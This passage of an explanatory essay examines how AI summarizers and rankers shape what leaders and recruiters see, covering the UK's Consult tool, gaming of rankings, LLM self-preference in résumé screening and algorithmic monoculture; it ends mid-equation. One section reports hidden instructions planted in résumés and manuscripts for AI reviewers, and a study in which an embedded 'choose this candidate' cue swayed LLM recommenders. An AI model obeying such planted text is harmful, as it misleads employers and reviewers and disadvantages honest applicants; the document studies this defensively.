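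Karkehabadi and colleagues tried another method. They changed one fact in the source and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the existing summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact. The method separated complete from incomplete summaries with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62 after they corrected for the effect of merely rewording the source. Someone must also name the fact to look for, so the method suits an auditor with a list of essential points better than a leader who doesn't know what the summary left out.

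### A summary that changed people's choices

The errors above matter for agenda-setting only if they change what readers decide. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* tested this directly, though with shoppers rather than executives. Its 70 participants read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

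On Dahl's measure, replacing the review with the summary had an M of 0.32. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, not "32% more likely" as the university describes it. The researchers deliberately chose summaries that drastically changed the framing, for instance from negative to positive, so the experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change a choice. An ordinary summary would presumably have a much smaller effect.

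*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), which reported the experiment, also measured how common such distortions are. Summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 26% of cases and gave noticeably more weight to its early parts in 10%. The models tested were mostly small, and the only one from OpenAI was GPT-3.5.

A summary can change the sentiment of a text without being wrong. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025, earlier version) gives the example of a customer who praises a tablet at length and then says she is returning it. The researchers' classifier rated the review neutral and the summary negative. The negative summary seems fair for someone deciding whether to buy the tablet.

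*Soft Deception by Design*, a field study of AI summaries of hotel reviews, found that the summaries inflated sentiment most for low-rated hotels and those with few reviews. If the same happened with internal reports, leaders would get the most inflated summaries of the projects in most trouble, where they most need accuracy, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Consult and the public's comments

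The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to analyse the responses. Consult first identifies common themes in the responses to a question. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. Policymakers see how often each theme came up and can open the original responses.

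A count like this would have revealed the three hundred fee complaints that the bank's fraud score hid.

Evaluators compared Consult's choice of themes with that of human reviewers, using a measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also assigned, and R is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult also assigned. If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, then P is 1, R is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The scores below are averages over many responses.

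| Consultation | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, on cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission, on water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Department for Work and Pensions, on disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The figures don't quite establish the government's conclusion that Consult is at least as accurate as people. In the Scottish and benefits evaluations, reviewers saw Consult's themes first and changed those they disagreed with. Each reviewer's version will usually be closer to Consult's than to another reviewer's, even if Consult's themes are poor.

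The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that, in the benefits consultation, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers matched each other for 65%. If two reviewers each left a random 73% of responses unchanged, they would both leave only 53% unchanged. Consult would therefore have scored higher on this comparison unless the reviewers often made identical changes. The two figures also come from different phases of the evaluation, and officials revised the themes in between.

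In the evaluation, 125 reviewers, who typically spent about 19 seconds on a response, found fairly little to correct. The Incubator would have to hide Consult's answers from them to learn whether they would have chosen the same themes unprompted. It would also help if someone other than the tool's maker ran the test.

Consult looks reliable enough for the most common themes. In the benefits consultation, reviewers' changes moved a theme by half a place in the ranking on average, and Consult did equally well on responses from people with and without a disability.

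### One response among fifty thousand

A count of themes shows what many people think, but it can easily hide a response that matters because of what one person knows, such as an engineer's comment that a proposed rule would make a common type of pump illegal.

Consult is poor at detecting responses that fit none of its themes. In the Scottish consultation, it used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*). Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or only marked a negative tone. The reviewers later concluded that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, before it was condensed for approval. Whoever shortens the list therefore has agenda-setting power over the consultation, because themes left off it are not counted.

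In the benefits evaluation, Consult couldn't choose "None of the above", but reviewers chose it for 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200 of the 70,738 in the main phase. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes the low figure as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, but 3,200 substantive answers on other subjects could include several like the engineer's. The test of theme rankings also excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, so it could not detect mistakes about rare themes.

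Officials who analyse a consultation by hand also often draw up the themes from a sample. But they then read every response, so somebody sees the engineer's point and may mention it to a colleague. The Independent Water Commission received over 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish reviewers' typical pace of 23 seconds per response, the experts could check about 3,400 responses in that time, or 7% of the total. Most of the rest were probably never read by a person, although their themes were counted.

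The Independent Water Commission's staff also read stakeholders' responses in detail. This protects expert organizations, but not an engineer who writes in her own name. She can at least look for her point in the *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence*, which the Commission published to help readers understand the evidence behind its report. The stakes were high, since the government later decided to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

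Mass campaigns can make rare points even harder to find. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews overrepresent fake ones, because the software looks for common themes and fake reviews tend to resemble each other. Letters based on a campaign's template also resemble each other, though the people who send them are real. The Incubator for AI evaluated campaign responses to the benefits consultation separately from the others. Reporting them separately as well would let a minister see both how many people joined the campaign and what everyone else wrote. (Text that someone plants to influence a model is a different problem.)

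A department could handle rare points by having staff read every response that fits no theme. At a minute each, 3,200 responses would take one person about 53 hours. That is a manageable amount of work for a consultation on disability benefits, but the approach works only if the software can identify those responses, which Consult did badly in Scotland.

### The assistant and the chief of staff

No leader reads everything, so it makes sense to compare an assistant with a good chief of staff.

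A chief of staff usually understands the leader better than an AI assistant does. She may know that the chief executive promised the union an answer yesterday, or that a polite note from one particular director means trouble. An assistant has access to far more of the leader's correspondence than any person could remember, but not to conversations that nobody recorded. A chief of staff also has interests of her own, and the manager Pettigrew studied used a similar position to influence a computer purchase. An assistant has no career to advance, though its maker or administrator may want something from the leader.

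If a chief of staff withholds the lawyers' warning, the chief executive can ask her why and dismiss her if the answer is bad, which gives her a reason to be careful. Nobody can hold software to account this way, and it may be unclear whether the person who bought it, the person who configured it or the leader who relied on it is responsible. But a chief of staff seldom records what she decided not to mention, whereas an organization that saves both the source and the summary can check later what the assistant left out.

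People are less consistent than they may think. In the water consultation, two experienced groups of reviewers agreed only 55% of the time. Using a single model for all the responses avoids differences between readers, but the model also repeats its mistakes throughout. If twenty ministers each have their own chief of staff, a warning that one chief of staff overlooks may still reach the cabinet through another. This is less likely if all twenty ministers use the same AI assistant, because it may overlook the warning for all of them.

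Using different models may not reduce bias much, because the models can share preferences. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang et al., 2026) asked ten models to agree or disagree with statements about work, in 12 languages. All ten favoured remote work over office work, a four-day week over a five-day one, and AI-assisted hiring over hiring by people alone. The study did not test summaries, but a leader considering a return to the office would want to know whether a preference for remote work affects how her assistant summarizes the arguments.

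The assistant's main advantage is probably that the leader can check its summaries. After a spoken briefing, she has no source to compare it with, but an assistant can link each point to the original document. She can then check a sample instead of opening every document. If one summary in ten has a serious omission and she compares five randomly chosen summaries with their sources each day, she has a 41% chance of finding at least one omission on the first day and a 93% chance by the end of a working week. This assumes that she recognizes omissions and keeps checking even if she finds none in the first few days.

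### When an assistant widens what a leader takes in

Most of the evidence above compares a summary with its source or with a careful human summary. Without a summary, though, a busy leader would often never open the document, so an assistant that makes mistakes could still leave her much better informed.

Suppose a minister receives 200 documents a week, and 20 of them contain something she would want to act on. Her office picks 40 for her to read, including 10 of the important ones. If an AI assistant instead summarizes all 200, and its summaries convey the important point in 80% of cases, she learns of 16 important matters rather than 10. At 40%, she learns of only eight. Judging whether an assistant leaves a leader better or worse informed therefore requires knowing both its error rate and how much the old method missed.

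The Scottish reviewers gave some support to the optimistic case. They told Makinson and colleagues that Consult saved them a lot of time, which they could spend on what the responses meant for policy. They also thought it reduced bias, because the themes came from the responses rather than from officials' expectations. These are the impressions of a handful of people who still had to check every response.

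Time savings alone don't show that an assistant keeps a leader well informed. The UK government cites a trial suggesting that Copilot could save officials two weeks a year, but they may spend that time on anything. A better test would randomly choose which weeks a minister's office uses the assistant and which weeks it uses its usual method. Independent readers, not told which method the office had used, would read all the originals and mark what the minister would want to act on. The researchers would then count how many of these matters she knew about at the end of the week, and check whether she decided anything differently as a result.

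The readers should also mark which matters came from people outside her usual circle. The assistant in the example raises the number of matters she learns about from 10 to 16, but the four it misses could be all the warnings that came from outside that circle.

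## How people change what they submit to rise in a ranking

People who know that software will sort their applications or complaints can change what they write. *Gaming* means changing a ranker's input to rise in the ranking, without a matching change in what the ranking is supposed to measure. An applicant who lists a programming language she has never used is gaming. If she learns the language, she is improving, even if she does so only to rise in the ranking.

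People can game a ranking without lying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts counting books in its admissions. Parents can then buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The number they report is true, but it no longer predicts how well the child will do.

### A true résumé in the ranker's words

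Suppose a nurse writes that she "looked after people recovering from heart operations". The hospital's software looks for "post-operative cardiac care" and gives her 55 out of 100. When she uses that phrase instead, her score rises to 80. The edit did not make her a better nurse, so by the definition she has gamed the ranker. But if her experience deserves an 80, she has corrected the ranker's mistake.

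It seems better to judge the change by whether it made her score more accurate than by whether she made it to suit the software. A recruiter who knew her work and saw both versions would presumably accept the higher score, but would object if she had added a kind of surgery she had never seen.

An experiment suggests that help with wording can be harmless to employers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* covers nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market, some of whom got help from software that corrected their writing but did not generate text. Those who got help were hired 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and there was no evidence that their employers were less satisfied. The researchers think clearer writing made it easier for employers to judge ability.

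The nurse's edit can still hurt someone else. If the recruiter reads only the top 100 applications, the nurse's move into that group pushes another applicant down to position 101. That applicant may be an equally good nurse who didn't know which phrase to use.

### What happens when the organization raises the cutoff

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a two-player game. The organization publishes a rule for accepting people. Each person then decides whether to change what the organization sees, and does so only if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of making the change.

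Suppose 1,000 people apply for a training scheme, and ten of them deserve each whole-number score from 0 to 99. Those who deserve 70 or more are qualified, so the cutoff is 70. A place is worth 10 units to everyone, and each false point takes 1 unit of time, money or worry. Someone who deserves 61 gains by adding nine false points to reach the cutoff. Someone who deserves 60 would need ten and only break even, so she doesn't bother.

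The organization could respond by raising the cutoff to 80. Nobody who deserves less than 70 would then find it worthwhile to game the score, but honest people who deserve between 70 and 79 would fail.

| Who games when it pays | Cutoff | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| Everybody | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Half | 70 | 45 | 0 |
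| Half | 80 | 0 | 55 |

If everybody games, the higher cutoff works well. It wrongly rejects only the ten people at exactly 70, who would just break even by gaming, and a cutoff of 79 would admit them too. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of costs, an organization that knows the cost of gaming can learn a rule almost as accurate as any rule could be once people respond to it.

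The rule is accurate only because qualified people game the ranking too. If half of them refuse, the cutoff of 80 replaces 45 mistaken acceptances with 55 mistaken rejections, and 45 of the people mistakenly rejected failed because they were honest.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this burden as the average cost a qualified person must incur to be accepted. In the example, it is zero at a cutoff of 70 and about 1.8 points at 80. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, an organization that makes its decisions more accurate by adjusting for gaming also increases the burden on qualified people. They therefore suggest a cutoff between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate.

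### When false points cost some people more

Raising a score is easier for some applicants than for others. Some can afford a résumé adviser or have a cousin in human resources, while others apply on a phone after a night shift. Suppose each false point takes richer applicants 1 unit of effort and poorer applicants 2. Richer applicants will then add up to nine false points to their scores, but poorer applicants will add only up to four.

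A cutoff of 79 perfectly separates qualified from unqualified applicants among the richer ones, and a cutoff of 74 does the same among the poorer ones. An employer that must use one cutoff for everybody will therefore misjudge some applicants. At 76, richer applicants who deserve scores of 67 to 69 get in although they are unqualified, while poorer applicants who deserve 70 or 71 are rejected although they are qualified.

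Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) show in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that this pattern is general in their model. Whenever one group finds gaming harder, the organization's best rule accepts some unqualified members of the advantaged group and rejects some qualified members of the disadvantaged group. In some cases in the model, subsidizing the disadvantaged group, for example with free coaching, leaves both groups worse off. The organization adjusts its rule in response, and only the organization gains.

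These theorems apply to people who know the rule and calculate perfectly. Real applicants guess, so the exact numbers are unlikely to hold in practice. The direction of the effect is still plausible wherever gaming the ranking takes money or inside knowledge.

### Scores that reward honest effort

An organization can also try to reward improvement more than gaming. Suppose an employer scores a task that applicants do at home and a test they take in the office. An hour of practice raises both scores by one point. An hour of copying other people's work raises the home score by 1.5 points, and an hour of memorizing leaked questions raises the test score by the same amount.

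If only the home task counts, an applicant earns 1.5 points an hour by copying and one by practising. If the two scores count equally, practice still earns one point an hour but each trick earns only 0.75, so the applicant does better to practise. If the tricks are too effective, no weighting makes practice the better choice. For example, if each trick raised its own score by three points an hour, at least one would always earn more than practice.

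In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) identify when a scoring rule can encourage the effort an evaluator wants. They prove that if any reasonable rule can do it, a simple weighted sum can too. An employer therefore doesn't need a complicated formula to discourage gaming, but does need evidence that is hard to fake all at once.

Repeated assessment helps as well, because a skill lasts longer than a trick. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), people never choose improvement if

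(1 − βγ) × c⁺ > c⁻

Suppose a point of real improvement takes 3 units of effort and a false point takes 1. In a single assessment, everyone who wants the extra point fakes it. Over a series of assessments, people can carry real improvement forward. If they keep 90% of it from one assessment to the next, and value the next assessment 90% as much as the current one, the long-run effort for a real point falls to 0.57 units. A well-designed series can then make learning the better choice.

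People just below a cutoff may be the hardest to dissuade from gaming a ranking. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they tend to prefer gaming, which takes little effort but may not work, to improvement, which is certain to work but takes a lot of effort.

### Résumés in the style of the model that reads them

Applicants now often use a language model to write a résumé that another language model will read. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tests whether models favour their own writing.

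The study used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. For each one, a model wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé, within a set length range. The same model then compared its summary with the human-written one and chose the stronger. Because both summaries described the same person, a difference in qualifications could not explain the choice.

After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the larger models' bias toward their own summaries was 67% to 82%. This percentage is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human one. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Smaller models showed much less bias, and one showed none.

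The adjustment may not have captured everything that makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The three models they checked this way still chose their own summaries in cases where people thought the human-written one was better.

The term "self-preference" may be too narrow, because GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. The models could partly be favoring a style that many of them share, in which case an applicant might gain from using almost any of them.

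Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 runs in each. In every run, a model chose four of ten résumés, which were a human-written and an AI-written version for each of five candidates. Résumés written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than the human-written ones. If this is the ratio of the two kinds on the shortlist, the model's own résumés took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places instead of two. The effect was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in those such as agriculture.

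Real applicants differ in experience as well as wording, so the effect on an actual shortlist could be much smaller. Employers can also reduce the bias. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who or what had written a résumé cut its bias from 82% to 61%. A majority vote between GPT-4o and two small models cut it to 30%, but Xu and colleagues do not report whether the three models together still chose the better résumé reliably. Small models might reduce the bias just by choosing almost at random.

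### What a cover letter is worth when anyone can generate one

Employers can learn about an applicant from a cover letter partly because writing one takes effort. Before language models were common, an applicant who wrote about the particular job had probably read the advertisement and wanted the job. Economists call such a letter a *signal*, which is informative because it takes good candidates less effort to produce than bad ones.

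Two research teams studied how this signal changed on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as building a website. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to measure how closely each proposal matched the job. Before AI tools spread, a clearly better-tailored proposal (one standard deviation above another) helped a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. This was a substantial advantage, since most bids in their data were between $30 and $250. After the tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job.

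*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines a writing tool that the platform gave some of its paying members in April 2023. Across 5.8 million bids, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the launch. The fall was larger among experienced employers, who may have noticed the change sooner.

As workers' letters lost influence, employers turned to evidence that was harder to fake. The correlation between a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past work, and getting a reply from an employer rose by 22%. Because that score also sets the default order in which employers see bids, the platform's ranking became more closely tied to who got a reply. Newcomers without a record probably suffered.

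The two teams differ on how much damage this does. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals reveal nothing, and found that the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lost little because they also paid lower wages. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the months after the tool appeared. Both results could be right, because Cui and colleagues observed a short period in which proposals had become less informative but still revealed something about workers.

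In the two field experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved job application letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

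### Text that only the software reads

Some people hide text in a document so that software extracts it but a human reader does not notice it. The text may be an instruction, such as a request to rate the applicant highly, or extra information, such as skills.

Mohan Zhang and colleagues analysed 196,682 résumés from the recruiting service hireEZ and found hidden text of this kind in 2,030 of them, about 1%. More than 90% of those résumés contained no command, only material such as lists of skills or past jobs, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026), a Japanese summary of the study. News coverage such as Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, described all the hidden text as instructions. Hiding such material can work on an old-fashioned keyword filter, and applicants were doing it before generative AI became popular. The rate of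 hidden text was already 0.6% to 0.8% between 2019 and 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back to 0.67% in late 2025.

The study did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone, and its detectors make some mistakes. Comparing what a page shows with what software extracts from it can reveal much of the hidden text, and hireEZ now uses such checks.

Some scientists have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such papers, which were posted online before publication. Some of the instructions only asked for a positive review, and others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation. The article rejects the possible defence that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI, because they consistently favoured the papers' own authors. A trap could just as well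 have asked for a harmless odd word in the review.

Software can also give weight to visible details that should not matter. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose the best of five candidates for a job. One candidate met all three criteria, and the others met two. The researchers then added an irrelevant cue to one of the weaker candidates. The table shows how often each model chose the best candidate without the cue and with it.

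| Cue added to a weaker candidate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to choose this candidate | 64.5% → 25.5% | 67.5% → 94.5% | 82% → 61.5% | 80% → 55% |
| Praise from an authority | 64.5% → 44% | 83.5% → 41.5% | 82% → 73.5% | 80% → 74.5% |
| An irrelevant remark | 64.5% → 45% | 56.5% → 47.5% | 82% → 71.5% | 80% → 51% |
| A claim that a rival wants the candidate | 64.5% → 71% | 76.5% → 83.5% | 82% → 86% | 80% → 88% |

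Some of these effects are very large, but the results are noisy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in the hiring tests varied between 56.5% and 91% without any cue, so its apparent gain after an adverse instruction may mean little. Praise from a chief executive may also be relevant, and a human recruiter might give it some weight too, though she could call to check it.

The cues worked because the candidates were closely matched. When the weaker candidates met only one criterion, GPT-4o chose the best candidate at least 98% of the time, with or without a cue. A warning in the prompt also removed most of the effect on GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may be less affected by such cues. An employer would still want to test its own system on candidates near the cutoff, who are usually closely matched, especially as human reviewers often follow the system's recommendation.

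### Staff who inflate urgency

Insiders can game a ranking on someone else's behalf. In the United States, for example, a patient's place on the heart transplant waiting list depends partly on treatment that a doctor chooses. In October 2018 the national rules replaced three main levels of urgency with six. A patient with a balloon pump, a temporary device that supports the heart, can qualify for the second-highest level. Doctors can also request an exception if they think the rules understate the danger to a patient.

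In a 2020 study, William Parker and colleagues compared the patients hospitals listed before and after the change. After the change, hospitals listed more patients with balloon pumps and more through exceptions. More patients ended up in the high-priority levels than earlier practice would have predicted.

This does not prove that any doctor exaggerated. Some patients may have needed a pump all along, and the new rules may have prompted doctors to use one. But a pump can cause bleeding and infection, so if a doctor inserts one mainly to move a patient up the list, some of the harm from gaming may fall on that patient. The doctor may feel she has no choice if she believes other hospitals are doing the same.

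The earlier queueing example shows why such behaviour spreads. At 95% load, a caseworker who marks one ordinary item as urgent cuts that item's expected wait from 3.8 hours to about 11 minutes, and nobody else notices. If every caseworker does this with every item, the queue becomes first come, first served, and real emergencies wait 1.9 hours like everything else.

Objective measurements make it harder to exaggerate urgency. The 2018 transplant rules required evidence of dangerously poor circulation for some treatments, but exceptions offer a way around such requirements. An office could instead limit how many items each team may mark urgent, so that staff have to choose between their own cases. The limit would need to allow for surges, because otherwise it would be unfair to a team having an unusually bad week.

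### Should the criteria be secret?

Organizations often hide their criteria to prevent gaming, as Canada's immigration department does with its visa triage rules. Secrecy can work for a time. In the training-scheme example, if only one applicant in ten knows how the score works, the number of unqualified people who get past the cutoff score of 70 by gaming falls from 90 to 9.

Those nine all have inside knowledge, however. Kleinberg and Raghavan object to secrecy partly because it creates an inequality between insiders and everyone else. Hardt and colleagues add that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. For example, an adviser who has sent out 500 résumés and recorded the replies may know more about a ranker than the recruiter who uses it.

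Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. The nurse who scored 55 cannot object to the missing phrase if nobody tells her that it mattered. Even if the law does not entitle her to an explanation, the hospital has a reason to give her one, because it is losing a good nurse.

How much an organization publishes about its ranking criteria should depend on how easily people can fake each one. An employer loses nothing by announcing that a job requires a nursing licence, because it can check the licence. If it announces that a certain phrase adds 25 points, all applicants will use the phrase. That would be a good reason to stop awarding points for it, because a criterion that works only while it is secret already favours whoever finds out about it.

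A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria, let people see and correct what the software recorded about them, and show the exact weights and fraud-detection methods only to independent reviewers. This would not stop gaming, but it would narrow the gap between applicants with and without an adviser.

### Power for those who understand the ranker

Applicants who game a ranking gain some of the power to set the agenda, because they influence which applications get read. Suppose a recruiter reads the top 100 of 1,000 applications, and 40 applicants from further down learn how to get into that group. They displace 40 others, whose applications the recruiter no longer sees. The recruiter reads as carefully as before but has no way of noticing that the top 100 has changed.

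Any one applicant has only a small share of the agenda-setting power. She can get her own name onto the recruiter's list, but she can't choose who else is on it, and the recruiter can still turn her down. Someone who helps many applicants has more influence. If a résumé service advises 300 of 1,000 applicants and understands the ranker well, its clients could fill most of the list.

The maker of a popular writing tool could have a similar effect without trying. If rankers do favour their own style, an employer that switches language models might immediately drop some users of the old model's writing tool from the shortlist and add other applicants, even though neither the applicants nor the recruiter had done anything differently.

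## Who holds the power, and when filtering serves the decision-maker

An employer that switches language models may get a different shortlist, but someone has to decide to switch. Several people could have agenda-setting power over that shortlist: the vendor who builds the ranker, the staff who set its criteria and cutoffs, the executive who ordered its use, and the person who approves the hires. Some writers would add the software itself.

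The table shows how each of them fares on four tests. The answers are typical for a company that buys its hiring software, but they vary by contract and product.

| Candidate | Can change the cutoff? | Would notice a change? | Benefits how? | Can switch the ranker off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes, for many customers at once | Yes | Fees | Yes, by ending the service |
| Staff who set criteria | Yes, for their own employer | Only if the system logs changes | Less reading | Often, for a single job |
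| Executive | Only by ordering it | Rarely | Lower costs | Yes |
| Person who signs | Seldom | Rarely, because the list looks just as full | Saved time | No |
| Software | Only if somebody lets it | Only if somebody builds in a check | Not at all | No |

The ability to change the cutoff is the best evidence of power. Benefiting from the cutoff is the weakest evidence, because people can benefit by luck. It also matters whether anyone would notice a change, because power over a cutoff is much harder to restrain when nobody can see it being used.

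The executive can end the use of the software next month, but she can't use it to get a particular person hired unless she also controls the settings. The person who signs off on the hire can reject anyone on the list but can't choose a candidate she has never heard of.

Vendors and employers often share control. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The employer chose at least 50 of its current staff, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the vendor's standard cutoff was 0.5. An employer could therefore change who passed by choosing different staff, even if the cutoff stayed the same.

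Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues stress that calling some AI systems actors, as with states and companies, is a claim about what they do in society and does not make them persons. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) partly supports this view. When several AI agents work together, one agent's plan can define the task for the rest, and another's criticism can become the standard for the result, before any person sees it. But Liu argues that agents don't defend their status or form coalitions, and that organizations can copy or reset them cheaply.

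An ordinary ranker fails all four tests. A system that adjusts its own cutoff passes one, but somebody gave it that permission and can withdraw it. The case for saying that software holds power would be stronger if switching it off would bring the organization to a halt.

### One screen for ten employers

A vendor's power also depends on how many organizations use its ranker. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's software rejects half of them before a human reads their applications. If the ten screens are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about one applicant never reaches a human reader. If all ten employers use the same screen, it rejects the same 500 people every time, and no human at any of the employers reads their applications.

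| Different screens among the ten employers | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 1 | 500 |

By Dahl's measure, M, a vendor has far more power when employers share its screen. With ten independent screens, an applicant rejected by one vendor's software still has a 99.8% chance of passing at least one of the others, so that vendor's M for whether any employer reads her application is only 0.002. With one shared screen, the vendor's M is 1.

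Real vendors fall somewhere in between. Bommasani and colleagues analysed pymetrics records from 2018 to 2022, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. These estimates are rough because rejection rates varied by position, but the researchers' own comparison allowed for that variation and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

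One reason is that applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, so the vendor reused their results. In 42 cases, different companies even used the same model.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people who applied only to jobs related to their earlier applications would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the screens were independent.

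These results show that the employers' rejections were correlated, but not how much the shared vendor contributed. Even without a shared vendor, ten employers would tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But the researchers had made those résumés about equally appealing, so the companies had few differences in quality to agree about. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the pymetrics data contain no independent measure of applicants' quality. The data also don't record what employers did with the recommendations.

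Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic objection to the ten-employer calculation in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which is that a shared screen doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If each of the ten employers has one vacancy, 990 people miss out whether or not the employers share a screen, though not the same 990. They also doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

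Hedden and Raghavan are right that the calculation does not measure unemployment. It does bear on power, because whoever controls the shared screen determines which 500 people all ten employers can choose from. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, since investigators have only one system to examine.

### When a better ranker leads to worse hires

Employers can be worse off as a group if they share a ranking system, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that this can happen when two firms each hire one person, in random order, and each firm prefers to use the shared ranking whatever the other does.

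In an invented example, two companies choose from three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each company's recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, and a program available to both does so 70% of the time. The rest of each ranking is random. The table shows a company's chance of hiring her.

| What the company uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
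| The program | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The program is the better choice in both columns, so both companies adopt it. Between them, they then hire her 85% of the time, compared with 88% if both had relied on their own recruiters. When the program fails to rank her first, the second company uses the same faulty list, whereas a second recruiter would have assessed the candidates independently.

The loss is small, and it disappears if the program is accurate enough. At 80% accuracy, the two companies would hire her 90% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most a hiring market of this general kind can lose when firms choose selfishly, and concludes that the danger to overall welfare does not seem grave.

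Hedden and Raghavan also simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and found that averaging many separate assessments into one shared score worked best, though they doubt that companies would pay to collect so many. They take most seriously the objection that a shared ranker may stop learning. If it underrates a kind of candidate early on, nobody hires such people, so nobody discovers the mistake. In their simulations, several systems that kept separate records were more likely to find the better option, because bad luck in one did not spread to the others.

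### The case for filtering

A recruiter who refuses to use ranking software still can't read 1,000 applications. Which ones she reads will then depend on order of arrival or a clerk's unwritten preferences. Removing the software moves the agenda-setting power to someone else or leaves the selection to chance.

A good filter can also give a leader more control over what matters to her, as it did for the minister who learned of 16 important matters a week instead of 10. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues more broadly that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to AI that shares their aims could increase their effective control.

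For any single decision, this seems right. A leader loses nothing by using a filter that finds more of what she wants than she could find herself. But over many decisions, she may stop checking whether the filter still finds more than she would.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this process for an AI that can only give advice. The share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes from one round to the next:

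ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

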